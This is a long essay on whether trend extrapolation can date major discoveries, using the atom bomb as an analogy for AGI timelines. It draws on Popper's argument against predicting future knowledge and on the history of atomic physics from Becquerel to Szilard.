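# Can trend extrapolation predict major discoveries? The atom-bomb analogy and AGI timelines

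## What the argument says and what it is used for

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by extending the line or curve that fits its past values. A parent does this by marking a child's height on a door frame every birthday and guessing next year's mark from the spacing of the old ones. The standard example in technology is Moore's law. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes it as a prediction of computer processing performance from its past rate of improvement.

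The atom-bomb analogy is an argument about where trend extrapolation fails. In it, a forecaster in the 1930s plots the power of explosives, pound for pound, over the past thousand years or so. Katja Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, gives the record in tree stumps. A weight of explosive that could blow up one stump in the year 800 could blow up a little over three in the 1930s. Extending that curve for another decade gives a gain of about one percent, but a decade later the atom bomb raised the figure to about nine thousand stumps. No extrapolation of the curve would have predicted this, because every explosive on the chart got its energy from chemical reactions and the bomb got its energy from atomic nuclei.

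This forecaster is fictional, but the decade had real ones. Time's *Whither Technology?* reported on *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a 450,000-word study that a government subcommittee under the sociologist William Ogburn prepared for President Roosevelt in 1937. The study urged planning boards to look into thirteen inventions that already existed in some form, including the mechanical cotton picker, air conditioning, television and synthetic rubber.

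People now apply the analogy to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Definitions vary, so a forecast makes sense only alongside the definition it uses. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will exist, and is best given as a probability distribution. For example, *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25 percent chance of it by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Here, an "early date" means a forecast that AGI is a few years away, and a "late date" means a forecast that it is many decades away. The more common terms "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are ambiguous, because someone who fears AGI would call an early date pessimistic.

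People who argue against early dates for AGI say that the curves of AI progress describe present methods, so extending them does not show that AGI is close. People who argue against late dates say that eminent physicists dismissed atomic power a few years before it arrived, so the lack of a known method does not show that AGI is far off. *Failures in technology forecasting?* is a reply to arguments of this second kind made by the philosopher Toby Ord and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk.

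### The argument in steps

Both uses rest on the same short piece of reasoning:

1. A curve of past performance records what known methods have achieved.
2. Some goals need a method that nobody has found yet.
3. Therefore the curve gives no date for reaching those goals.

Such a goal depends on a discovery because no one yet knows a method for reaching it. A discovery here means new knowledge of a principle or method, rather than an improvement to a known method. For example, the first person to find that yeast makes dough rise made a discovery, whereas a baker who gets better bread by adjusting the oven is improving a known method.

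The premise about known methods needs some care because discovery and improvement are hard to separate. Chemists had to find new compounds to extend the explosives curve from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene, which AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* identifies as the most effective explosive before the bomb. Extrapolation can therefore account for discoveries if they keep coming at about the old pace and each is worth about as much as the earlier ones, but not for a discovery that opens up a different source of gain. The National Research Council makes a milder claim, that extrapolation can work well in some situations but becomes harder to use when the forces that drove the trend change substantially.

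The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. It concerns only the curve as evidence and does not imply that the goal is near or far. In a text reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), the science-fiction writer claimed that breakthroughs, by their very nature, "can never be anticipated". That much broader claim would rule out every method of forecasting a discovery, and it needs its own argument.

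A separate objection to the argument above concerns the vertical axis of the chart. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. Nobody knows in advance which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of skill at chess. Even if the method stays the same and the curve continues exactly as drawn, the forecaster can't give a date, because nobody can mark the goal on the chart.

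If the curve gives no information, a forecaster can use other evidence, such as a reference class, the set of past cases from which one takes a frequency for a new case. For example, someone estimating how long a new kitchen will take can ask how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of class. *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential have rarely seen sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, but lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

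A forecaster can also estimate a hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. A light bulb with a constant hazard rate of 5 percent a year has about a 40 percent chance of failing within ten years, and calculating this does not require a trend in the bulb's brightness. Researchers test a forecasting method by running a hindcast, in which they give the method only the data up to some past year and score its predictions against what followed. For example, they might test a rule for predicting frost by using only weather records through 1990 to predict frosts in later years.

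Forecasters still use trend curves heavily for AI. One quantity they extrapolate is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A trainee who completes half of the jobs that take an experienced colleague an hour would have a time horizon of one hour.

### The date, the jump and the threshold

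People who cite the bomb may be asking when a discovery will come, how large a jump it will cause, or whether a particular system changes abruptly once it passes a threshold. The numbered argument is only about the date.

A discontinuity is a jump above a past trend, and its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a worker's pay has risen by 2 percent a year and then rises by 22 percent at once, the worker has received about ten years of raises in one step. The same discovery can be an enormous discontinuity or none at all, depending on the measure. AI Impacts estimates that the atom bomb was a jump of about seven thousand years in explosive power per unit of weight. The same investigation found no clear gain from the first bombs in explosive power per dollar, though it had little data on prices.

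Whether progress looks continuous also depends on the time scale of the chart. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* observes that world output over the past ten thousand years fits a single accelerating curve. One could call that growth continuous because it follows one trend, or discontinuous because the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia.

Jumps also happen without a discovery. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* lists the SS Great Eastern, for ship size, and the George Washington Bridge, for bridge span. Their builders far exceeded earlier sizes using techniques that engineers largely already had.

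The nuclear example has caused confusion about thresholds. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* begins from the impression that these weapons are "the marquee example of rapid technological change after crossing a critical threshold." That phrase combines two facts, which Grace (2015) separates in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*.

A nuclear pile is a heap of material whose atoms split when neutrons strike them, releasing more neutrons. Adding material has little effect until the pile reaches critical mass, the amount at which the reaction sustains itself. The reaction then runs much faster than the human actions that assembled the pile. Yudkowsky has used this as an analogy for AI, in which researchers add intelligence to a system with little result until, at some critical level, the system can improve itself and each improvement helps it make more. This is called recursive self-improvement.

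The other fact is that nuclear weapons are more powerful than chemical ones. Grace argues that the pile does not explain this, because chemical explosives also work by chain reactions. The jump came from a change of energy source. Nuclear reactions release energy on a very different scale from chemical reactions, and nothing in nature falls between the two.

She considers whether critical mass connects the two, but it can explain only a tiny part of the discontinuity. A bomb needs a certain density and volume of fissile uranium, which may be why the world never saw weak nuclear weapons between TNT and the first atom bombs. But nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium was important until after the discovery of fission in 1938, and the first nuclear detonation came less than seven years later. Critical mass can therefore explain only why weapons didn't grow stronger gradually within those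 seven years. If they had, each year would still have brought around a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. If she is right, the leap in weapon power is poor evidence that AI will advance in a leap. This does not weaken the case for recursive self-improvement, but that case has to rest on what is known about AI, because the pile illustrates the process but is not evidence that AI systems behave that way.

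The size of a jump matters for predicting its date in one respect. A forecaster who compares how fast AI is moving with how far it has to go assumes gradual progress, and Grace notes that such indicators are much less informative if progress is abrupt and uneven. Someone who expects a large jump therefore has a reason to distrust the trend, and can't use it to support either an early or a late date.

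### What people know about the goal

How far the argument applies depends on what people already know about the thing they want to date. If nobody has conceived of a goal, a forecaster cannot even ask when it will be reached. In an interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, the physicist David Deutsch gave the example of someone forecasting energy production in 1900, who would not have included nuclear energy because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know it could be a source of energy. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, quotes a similar case from Clarke. The philosopher Auguste Comte decided that the stars could never be more than reference points for astronomers. He could not have imagined the spectroscope, which splits starlight into its colours to reveal what stars are made of, and within half a century of his death almost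 all of astronomy was astrophysics.

Other goals are easy to describe, but nobody knows how to reach them. Kelly's test is whether a brilliant inventor of the past, such as Leonardo da Vinci, would understand what an invention does. Leonardo would understand the idea of teleportation, although even today no one could tell him how to build a teleporter. The numbered argument applies most directly to these goals, because people want a date but have no method whose progress they could plot.

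For other goals, people know the method and have the engineering left to do. A curve is most useful for these, but the engineering can still be hard. Ord (2022) broke the making of the bomb into steps such as acquiring graphite, laying out a reactor and separating plutonium, and needed a scale of difficulty that ran from work almost every major power could do in under a year to the largest industrial project ever undertaken. Experts may also fail to recognise that the method is known. The astronomer Simon Newcomb "proved" human flight impossible when, according to Clarke, all the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print.

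A goal can pass from one of these conditions to another, sometimes quickly. Deutsch's forecaster in 1900 could not have foreseen atomic energy. By the 1930s people were predicting it, and Clarke, in the text that Fabius Maximus reprints, says that Lord Rutherford made fun of them, though he had done more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom. Physicists mostly came to think nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939, according to AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that after Hiroshima, American officials knew such a bomb was possible and became obsessed with how long another country would need to build one.

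Whether a discovery counts as expected also depends on how the goal is described. Kelly counts atomic fission among the unexpected inventions, while Rutherford's mockery shows that some people did expect power from the atom. Both can be true, because people had thought of atomic power without thinking of fission as the way to get it.

People have already conceived of AGI as a goal, but they disagree about whether anyone knows how to build it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how. If he is right, the remaining work is mainly engineering. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, reports that around three quarters of AI experts do not think that scaling up large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, will lead to AGI. This is weaker evidence that a discovery is missing than it may appear, because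 an expert may doubt that scaling alone will suffice and still expect ordinary improvements to present methods to supply the rest.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander, whose timeline appears above, responds to the objection that AGI needs a "new paradigm" and is therefore too distant to worry about. He grants the need for the sake of argument but denies that AGI must therefore be distant, because that depends on how much of a new paradigm it requires. He lists landmark discoveries on the way to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer perceptrons in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The gaps shrink from decades to two years, but some of that shrinkage may come from hindsight, because anyone making such a list today will remember small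 recent steps more readily than small old ones.

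## Whether a future discovery can be predicted: the arguments from logic

If Clarke was right that nobody can ever anticipate a breakthrough, there is no need to check any forecaster's record. The best-known argument for such a claim comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who was writing about politics. He opposed what he called historicism, the view that people can use scientific laws of history to predict its next stages. His main example was Marxism. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* goes through Popper's 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935, but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the preface, he announced that he could now refute it on strictly logical grounds.

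### Popper's five steps

The refutation runs as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
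5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible, and historicism collapses.

Only the second step matters for dating a discovery, because that task does not depend on whether history follows laws. If the second step holds without qualification, it rules out dating discoveries by reference classes and hazard rates as well as by extrapolating curves.

Popper supports this step in two ways. First, he thinks it is convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Suppose a chemist announces on Monday the formula of a glue that she will discover on Friday. If the formula is right and she has good reason to believe it, she has already made the discovery on Monday. Popper accepts that this argument is not a proof.

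He developed the proof separately and published it in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. He concluded that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a computer that will finish a long calculation on Friday cannot give the answer on Monday unless it has done the calculation, or an equivalent one, by Monday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he extended this from single predictors to societies, concluding that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. This extension matters because a faster computer might provide one computer's answer early, but humanity has no more advanced society to consult.

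Popper wrote that his argument excludes predictions of historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. Economists can still test a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. He considered such conditional predictions typical of science. Astronomers can also predict an eclipse unconditionally, but only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and human society is none of these.

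He also objected to extrapolating from a trend alone. A scientific law is universal, whereas a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. A trend therefore needs an explanation before anyone can base a prediction on it. Farnam Street quotes his example that the most careful observation of one developing caterpillar will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

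But a gardener who has seen other caterpillars turn into butterflies can predict what this one will do, and roughly when, without understanding metamorphosis. A forecaster can do the same for a discovery if past discoveries resemble the next one closely enough, but we can't tell by logic alone whether they do.

### The wheel and the unasked question

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the predictor describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre's point is that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, which amounts to inventing it.

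Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about uncertainty, uses the same example in *The Black Swan*. A Stone Age planner who left the wheel out of a report on the future would miss most of what mattered, but a planner who could include it would already know how to build one. The book's prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, defines a Black Swan as an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and seems predictable once people have explained it afterwards. Taleb thinks a small number of these events account for most of history. He asks readers to list the inventions that have appeared since they were born and count how many "came on a schedule", and asserts that almost no notable discovery or technology came from planning. This claim is about the historical record rather than logic, so testing it would require a systematic count, which the prologue does not attempt.

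He also points out that whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a Black Swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. Similarly, researchers in a laboratory may expect a result that surprises everyone outside it.

The wheel is an unusual invention because a description of it is nearly a set of instructions for making it. Someone can describe a pill that cures malaria in a single dose without inventing one. Even MacIntyre's predictor could have avoided inventing the wheel by predicting only that someone would find a way for one person to move a load that took ten people to drag, without mentioning rims or hubs.

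However, people can describe what a future invention does only if they already have the concepts for it. The philosopher Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, argues that often they do not. People in antiquity had swords but did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, because they had neither concept. They could not have understood the half-life of californium even if someone had told them what it was. Rescher thinks that scientists a generation ago could not have raised most of the questions scientists now work on. If so, nobody today can list the questions the next generation will work on, let alone answer them.

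Discoveries also come from research that had a different purpose. Rescher's example is Louis Pasteur, who was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally inoculated some chickens with a weak culture. They fell ill but recovered. He later gave the same birds a fresh culture, strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, and they stayed healthy. This started a new line of research into protective inoculation, which a forecaster would not have found in Pasteur's earlier research plans.

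These cases show why a list of expected discoveries will always be incomplete. They have less force against a forecast about a goal that people can already describe. Rescher sees no inherent problem in predicting that a certain discovery will be made, but he thinks nobody can predict its detailed nature. He explains this as a trade-off between detail and security. Someone who estimates that a tree is 25 feet high may be quite sure that it is within 5 feet of that, and completely certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. A forecast of a discovery likewise becomes safer as it becomes vaguer, until it is too vague to be useful.

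Deutsch, the physicist who argued that a forecaster in 1900 could not have foreseen nuclear energy, distinguishes prediction from prophecy. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he uses "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and "prophecy" for any claim to know what is not yet knowable. On this definition, an eclipse forecast is a prediction, and a description of the physics of the year 2200 is a prophecy. Popper, by contrast, called the eclipse forecast a prophecy because it was unconditional, though he considered it legitimate. Deutsch's terms are useful once people agree on what is knowable, but they can't settle a dispute about whether the date of a discovery is knowable, because calling a forecast of that date a prophecy assumes that it isn't.

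### What a forecaster can still claim

The arguments so far concern the content of knowledge that nobody has yet. A pupil about to multiply 347 by 289 doesn't know the answer, and on Popper's reasoning she can't know it until she has worked it out. But she knows that she will get an answer and that it will take her a few minutes. She also knows that it will be odd, because both numbers are odd, and that it will lie between 60,000 (200 times 300) and 120,000 (300 times 400). Forecasters make the same kinds of claims about discoveries when they say that someone will solve a problem, that a solution has some chance of arriving by a date, or that its effects will stay within certain limits.

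Television is an example of predicting that someone will solve a stated problem. David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted it without understanding how to make a television set. They needed only to describe the result, moving pictures sent from one place and seen in another, clearly enough that anyone could later check whether they had been right. They did not know how to turn a picture into a signal and back again, which, according to Popper's argument, they could not have known in advance. Their forecast was therefore logically permissible, but that does not mean they had good grounds for it, since people can describe a teleporter equally clearly. A forecaster also needs some reason to think the problem is soluble, such as a partial success or an example in nature.

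Astronomers also predicted much of the content of Neptune's discovery. Uranus did not follow the orbit they expected from Newton's mechanics. Adams and Leverrier, working independently, assumed that the mechanics was right and that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. Galle, at the Berlin observatory, then found it there.

Adams and Leverrier's planet was still a conjecture until Galle saw it, so their prediction was about future knowledge. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, whose comment the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, pointed out that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers could have blamed the earth's atmosphere or a belt of asteroids hiding the planet. People can therefore write down future knowledge in advance as a well-supported guess. The chemist with the glue could have done the same by writing down a formula she had not yet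 tested. This works best where known laws already imply the new fact, and much less well for predicting the discovery of a new principle.

Someone can give the probability of finding an answer by a certain time without knowing the answer. Suppose a cyclist has forgotten the three-digit combination of her lock and tries 100 of the 1,000 possible settings an hour, without repeating any. She can't say which setting will open it, because if she knew that, she would already have finished. But she can say that she has a 10 percent chance of opening it within one hour and a 50 percent chance within five. These figures don't conflict with Popper's argument, because giving a probability of 50 percent isn't claiming to know what will happen.

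The cyclist's figures depend on her knowing how many settings there are and that one of them works. If there is an even chance that the lock has jammed and no setting will open it, her chance of success within five hours drops to 25 percent. Scientists looking for a new principle usually know neither how many possibilities there are nor whether any of them works. Rescher similarly argues that people can estimate how much gold or oil remains undiscovered because they know the size of the earth, but nobody knows the extent of undiscovered knowledge. A forecaster must therefore base any probability on something else, such as the rate at which people have solved comparable problems.

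Forecasters can also use known laws to set a limit on what any future invention will do. Popper held that every genuine scientific law forbids something. For example, the law of conservation of energy forbids perpetual motion machines. If an engine turns 25 percent of the energy in its petrol into motion, no improvement will ever get more than four times as much motion from burning the same amount of petrol. Forecasters can know this without knowing how future engines will work.

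Popper thought that social scientists could make claims of this form too. Vaden Masrani's *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* quotes a list of them from *The Poverty of Historicism*, including that a country cannot introduce agricultural tariffs and reduce the cost of living at the same time, and that it cannot have full employment without inflation. Popper offered these as examples of the form, without claiming that the evidence for them was good.

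Limits of this kind can fail in two ways. The law may be false, since on Popper's own view no number of successful tests can verify a universal law. Or the law may be true, but the forecaster may have applied it too narrowly. The fourfold limit holds for burning petrol, but it does not limit the energy that another process could release from the same weight of matter. Fission could therefore far exceed every chemical explosive without violating the conservation of energy.

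### Objections to Popper, and a defence

Gordon thinks the short argument for Popper's second step is a fallacy. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later but do not know now, so by definition nobody has any of it today. But this does not show that nobody can predict what people will later accept as knowledge, because any successful prediction of this kind falls outside the definition. Gordon compares the argument to a professor telling his class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because it is impossible to know the right answer to a question if you don't know it. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any questions the class can't answer.

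Gordon is willing to bet that discoveries nobody now expects will shape history. He objects that this expectation comes from the record of the past, whereas Popper claimed to have established it by logic. If Gordon is right, how far people can predict discoveries is an empirical question. The answer may vary between fields, and people can investigate it by checking old forecasts.

Gordon's objection does not apply to Popper's longer proof about predictors, because that proof does not rest on the same definition. But even if the proof shows that nobody can predict a result in full, it does not show that nobody can predict any feature of it, such as when it will arrive. The pupil, for example, can't know the product before she has calculated it, but she can correctly predict that it will be odd.

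Gordon also objects that Popper proves too little to refute Marxism. Even if nobody can foresee all important developments, somebody might still foresee one of them. Likewise, a forecaster does not need to know the whole future of science to be right about a single discovery.

Masrani and Brett Hall debated how far Popper's conclusion extends. Hall, who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, had claimed on Twitter that all predictions involving people are prophecies. The election of Javier Milei, a follower of the Austrian school of economics, as president of Argentina in November 2023 prompted the discussion. Masrani wanted to judge that school by how Argentina's economy did over the following four years, which meant saying in advance what results he expected.

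Masrani answers that Popper's proof is about the future course of human history, not every prediction that involves people. In his own papers, Milei forecast that a technological singularity would arrive at some unspecified time, which Masrani counts as a claim about the course of history. Milei also forecast that if Argentina lifted its currency controls without a very strong boost to confidence, inflation would climb to 150 percent in one case and around 450 percent in a worse one. Masrani doesn't object to forecasts like this, because they specify conditions and a time period, and anyone can check them afterwards.

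A dated forecast of a discovery shares features with both sides of this distinction. Its date makes it checkable, like the inflation forecast, but it also depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, which was the feature Popper cared about. The date lets people find out later whether the forecaster was right, but it gives them no more reason to believe the forecast now.

Masrani also tries to show that Hall's position contradicts itself. If every prediction about people had to be false, the prediction that his landlord will be upset about unpaid rent would be false, but so would the prediction that the landlord will not be upset. This argument works against the view that all such predictions are false, but not against the weaker view that nobody can have good grounds for them, since a person can guess correctly without any grounds. Masrani answers the weaker view better by arguing that testing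 a policy means comparing its results with what people expected. If nobody can have grounds for such expectations, nobody can find out that a policy was a mistake, and Popper himself thought it essential that voters be able to do this.

Masrani also predicts that Hall will either rebut him or publicly change his mind. Hall's reply appeared four hours after the post. The prediction was easy, because the two had agreed to an exchange and Hall had written his reply beforehand. Still, Masrani predicted a response without predicting its arguments, and someone who forecasts that a scientific problem will be solved is making the same kind of claim.

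People sometimes object that predictions about human behaviour change the behaviour. For example, a forecast that a problem is close to a solution may attract money and researchers to it. Masrani points out that measurement disturbs things in physics too. Checking the pressure of a tyre lets out some of the air, and physicists use statistics to deal with such disturbances. The comparison is less reassuring for discoveries. A mechanic can learn how much air escapes by checking tyres thousands of times, but nobody can repeat a first discovery to learn how much the forecast sped it up.

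Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (*Synthese*), reconstructs Popper's argument and defends it against some of its critics, but also argues that it rests on a weak form of historicism. Popper's first step seems the most open to this charge. It supports a conclusion about the future only if we assume that knowledge will go on influencing history as strongly as it has in the past. That assumption is very plausible, but it is itself a projection from past history, so someone who relies on Popper's argument can't consistently object to every such projection.

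### Why the limit applies to late dates too

If all these objections fail, and nobody can know when a discovery that depends on an unknown method will come, then a forecaster who says "within five years" has no support for that date, and neither does one who says "not for decades". The later date is also a claim about future knowledge, because it implies that nobody will find the method for decades. To know this, a forecaster would have to know enough about what people will discover in that time to be sure that none of it will provide the method.

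The lack of a good reason to expect the discovery sooner does not justify treating the late date as the default. Rescher points out in a related case that having no good reason to think science will change is different from having a good reason to think it will not. He recalls the apocryphal story of a nineteenth-century patent commissioner who resigned because there was nothing left to invent. Taleb similarly counts the failure of a highly expected event to happen as a Black Swan, so people who are sure that a discovery is coming are as exposed to one as people who are sure that it isn't.

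Deutsch thinks that prophecy is biased towards pessimism, because people can see today's problems but not the knowledge that will solve them. This suggests that forecasts would tend to put discoveries too late. But people also fail to foresee many obstacles, which would make them put discoveries too early. Logic does not show which effect is larger.

The unpredictability of discoveries doesn't support a low probability any more than a high one. Suppose one person gives AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving within five years, and another replies that discoveries are unpredictable and therefore gives it 2 percent. The second person has put 98 percent on AGI arriving later or never, and needs as much evidence for that as the first does for 60 percent, even though 2 percent may sound more modest. Popper's argument could justify declining to give any number. Taleb recommends something similar, spending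 less effort on predicting rare events and more on being robust to the bad ones and exposed to the good ones.

Even if the argument supports neither date, one can be more probable than the other. A period as short as five years usually deserves a lower probability than all the time after it. For example, someone who knows only that a neighbour will move house one day would be sensible to bet against this month. But that bet relies on some idea of how often people move, and the same idea limits how late a date one can defend. If the neighbour has a 10 percent chance of moving in any given year, the chance that it happens this month is below 1 percent, and the chance that it happens within thirty years is about 96 percent.

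## The atom bomb: what could have been forecast, and when

Physicists argued in public about atomic energy for almost forty years before they could release it, so we can check what a careful forecaster could have claimed at each stage. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects the physicists' statements from lectures, letters, newspapers and laboratory notebooks, none of which would appear on a chart of explosive power.

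### Energy without a way to release it

Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896 that uranium gives off radiation with no visible source of energy. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. That same year Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Ernest Rutherford in Montreal, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might only need a suitable detonator. Rutherford wrote more cautiously in his 1904 textbook. He reasoned that uranium and thorium differ from radium only in decaying more slowly, so they must hold a similar amount of energy, and that ordinary elements probably do too. Anyone who could control the rate of decay would get an enormous amount of energy from very little matter.

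Soddy estimated in 1915 that a pound of radioactive matter held as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite. Charles Parsons, an engineer, said in 1919 that radium held 2.5 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. These estimates differ by a factor of seven or eight, but both imply at least several hundred thousand times as much energy as the same weight of any chemical explosive.

However, nobody could make the energy come out faster. Every attempt to change the rate of radioactive decay had failed, and Soddy had pointed out that a radioactive atom, unlike a molecule in a chemical explosive, does not set off the next one when it breaks up. The chemist William Ramsay told the British Association in 1911 that the whole future of the human race would change if someone found a catalyst for radioactive decay, but nobody knew whether one existed.

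H. G. Wells gave a date anyway. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. In a passage reprinted in the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, a scientist called Holsten solves the problem of tapping the atom's energy in 1933, the year in which the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard actually thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But Wells did not derive the date from anything, and other people who knew about the same energy made very different forecasts. The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane thought in 1924 that people would travel to the moon first, but the bomb came 24 years before the first moon landing. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably control atomic energy, perhaps in the near future and perhaps only after a century. His range was about as narrow as the evidence allowed, but the evidence did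 not justify "inevitably", since it was still possible that no usable method existed.

The historian Henry Adams, whose autobiography appeared in 1918, drew a curve of Western civilization's progress since the Middle Ages, measured by its supply of energy. The curve rose faster and faster, and the discovery of radium made it steeper still. But people weren't using radium to heat houses or drive vehicles, so the steeper rise reflected a discovery about where energy was stored rather than an increase in the energy people could use.

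The sceptics also had arguments. Rutherford wrote to a friend in January 1922 that if atomic disintegration had been feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". The physicist Robert Millikan argued in 1928 that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking apart, and that these make up less than one percent of all matter. As Badash and colleagues observe, one percent of the earth's crust is still a lot of material, and Millikan ignored the energy that light elements release when they join together. The astronomer Arthur Eddington had suggested in 1920 that this process keeps the stars hot. By then a forecaster could cite a probable natural example of atomic energy but no way to reproduce it.

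### "Moonshine"

Two discoveries at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge in 1932 changed the situation. James Chadwick identified the neutron, a particle with no electric charge, which can therefore enter an atomic nucleus without being repelled. John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, far more than the energy of the proton that caused it. (An electron volt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. The most energetic chemical reactions release only a few electron volts each.)

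Newspapers predicted the end of manual labour, but only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it got back.

Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators in California, called this "purely a matter of marksmanship" and intended to raise the share of hits. Plotting that share year by year would not have helped a forecaster date atomic power, however smooth the curve, because atomic power did not come from proton beams. The physicist Arno Brasch doubted that accelerators would bring any early benefit and put his hopes in experiments on a Swiss mountain that used lightning to drive the particles. Badash and colleagues find that all the optimistic claims of the period relied on making known processes more efficient.

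Rutherford dismissed these hopes at the British Association's meeting on 11 September 1933, but newspapers differed on what he said. In the *New York Times* version, he limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. The London *Times* report, which *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces, has him calling the process a poor and inefficient way to produce energy and saying that anyone who looked to it for power was talking moonshine. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported simply that the hope of releasing the atom's energy had been "proved to be moonshine" by experiments.

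Rutherford's remark was correct as a statement about proton beams. Europhysics News (2011) also says that it holds for single reactions and that only a chain reaction would change that. But as a forecast about atomic energy in general, it could be correct only if nobody found another method, and Rutherford had no evidence that nobody would. When an American newspaper asked other scientists for their views, the physicist I. I. Rabi and two chemists agreed with Rutherford. H. H. Sheldon of New York University did not believe that people had finished discovering new fundamental principles. Sheldon was right, though he had no more idea than the others what the new principle would be.

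Rutherford may not have been giving his real opinion. In 1916 he said publicly that he hoped nobody would find a way to release atomic energy until "man is living at peace with his neighbours" (quoted in New Statesman, 2025). Around 1930 he suggested to Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and Hankey took this seriously. The historian John Jenkin, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, concludes that Rutherford's later dismissals were a deliberate policy to disguise and postpone the prospect of a terrible new weapon.

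Other evidence suggests that Rutherford's doubts were sincere. His 1922 letter, in which he said he slept soundly at night, was private, so he had less reason to pretend in it. In January 1936 he said in a public lecture, printed in *Nature*, that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them in large numbers using little energy. That was close to the right answer, and someone trying to hide the route to a weapon is unlikely to have published it. He may have worried about a weapon and still sincerely doubted that anyone could build one with the means then available.

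Toby Ord argues that even if Rutherford was hiding something, the case shows that people should not trust confident public denials by leading authorities. *Failures in technology forecasting?* replies that this lesson may apply only where experts have a motive to mislead, such as not wanting to draw attention to a danger. If Jenkin is right, the "moonshine" remark is much better evidence of how openly experts speak than of how well they forecast.

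### A chain reaction without an element

Szilard had fled Germany for London earlier in 1933. By his own later account, on 12 September he read the report of Rutherford's speech in *The Times* and had his idea while waiting at a traffic light. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could cause two more reactions, which would release four neutrons, and so on. A large enough lump of the element would then produce power or explode.

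The date of Szilard's neutron idea is uncertain. According to Badash and colleagues, he reacted to the speech by visiting Rutherford's laboratory with a different plan, a chain in which two known reactions would each supply the charged particles for the other. Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit anything, and the proposal irritated him. Badash and colleagues suggest that this reception may have turned Szilard's thoughts to neutrons, which would place the neutron idea some time after the morning at the traffic light. He applied for a patent in March 1934, so he had the idea within about six months of the speech. That is still very quick, but the timing is less of a coincidence than it appears, because Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into working on the problem.

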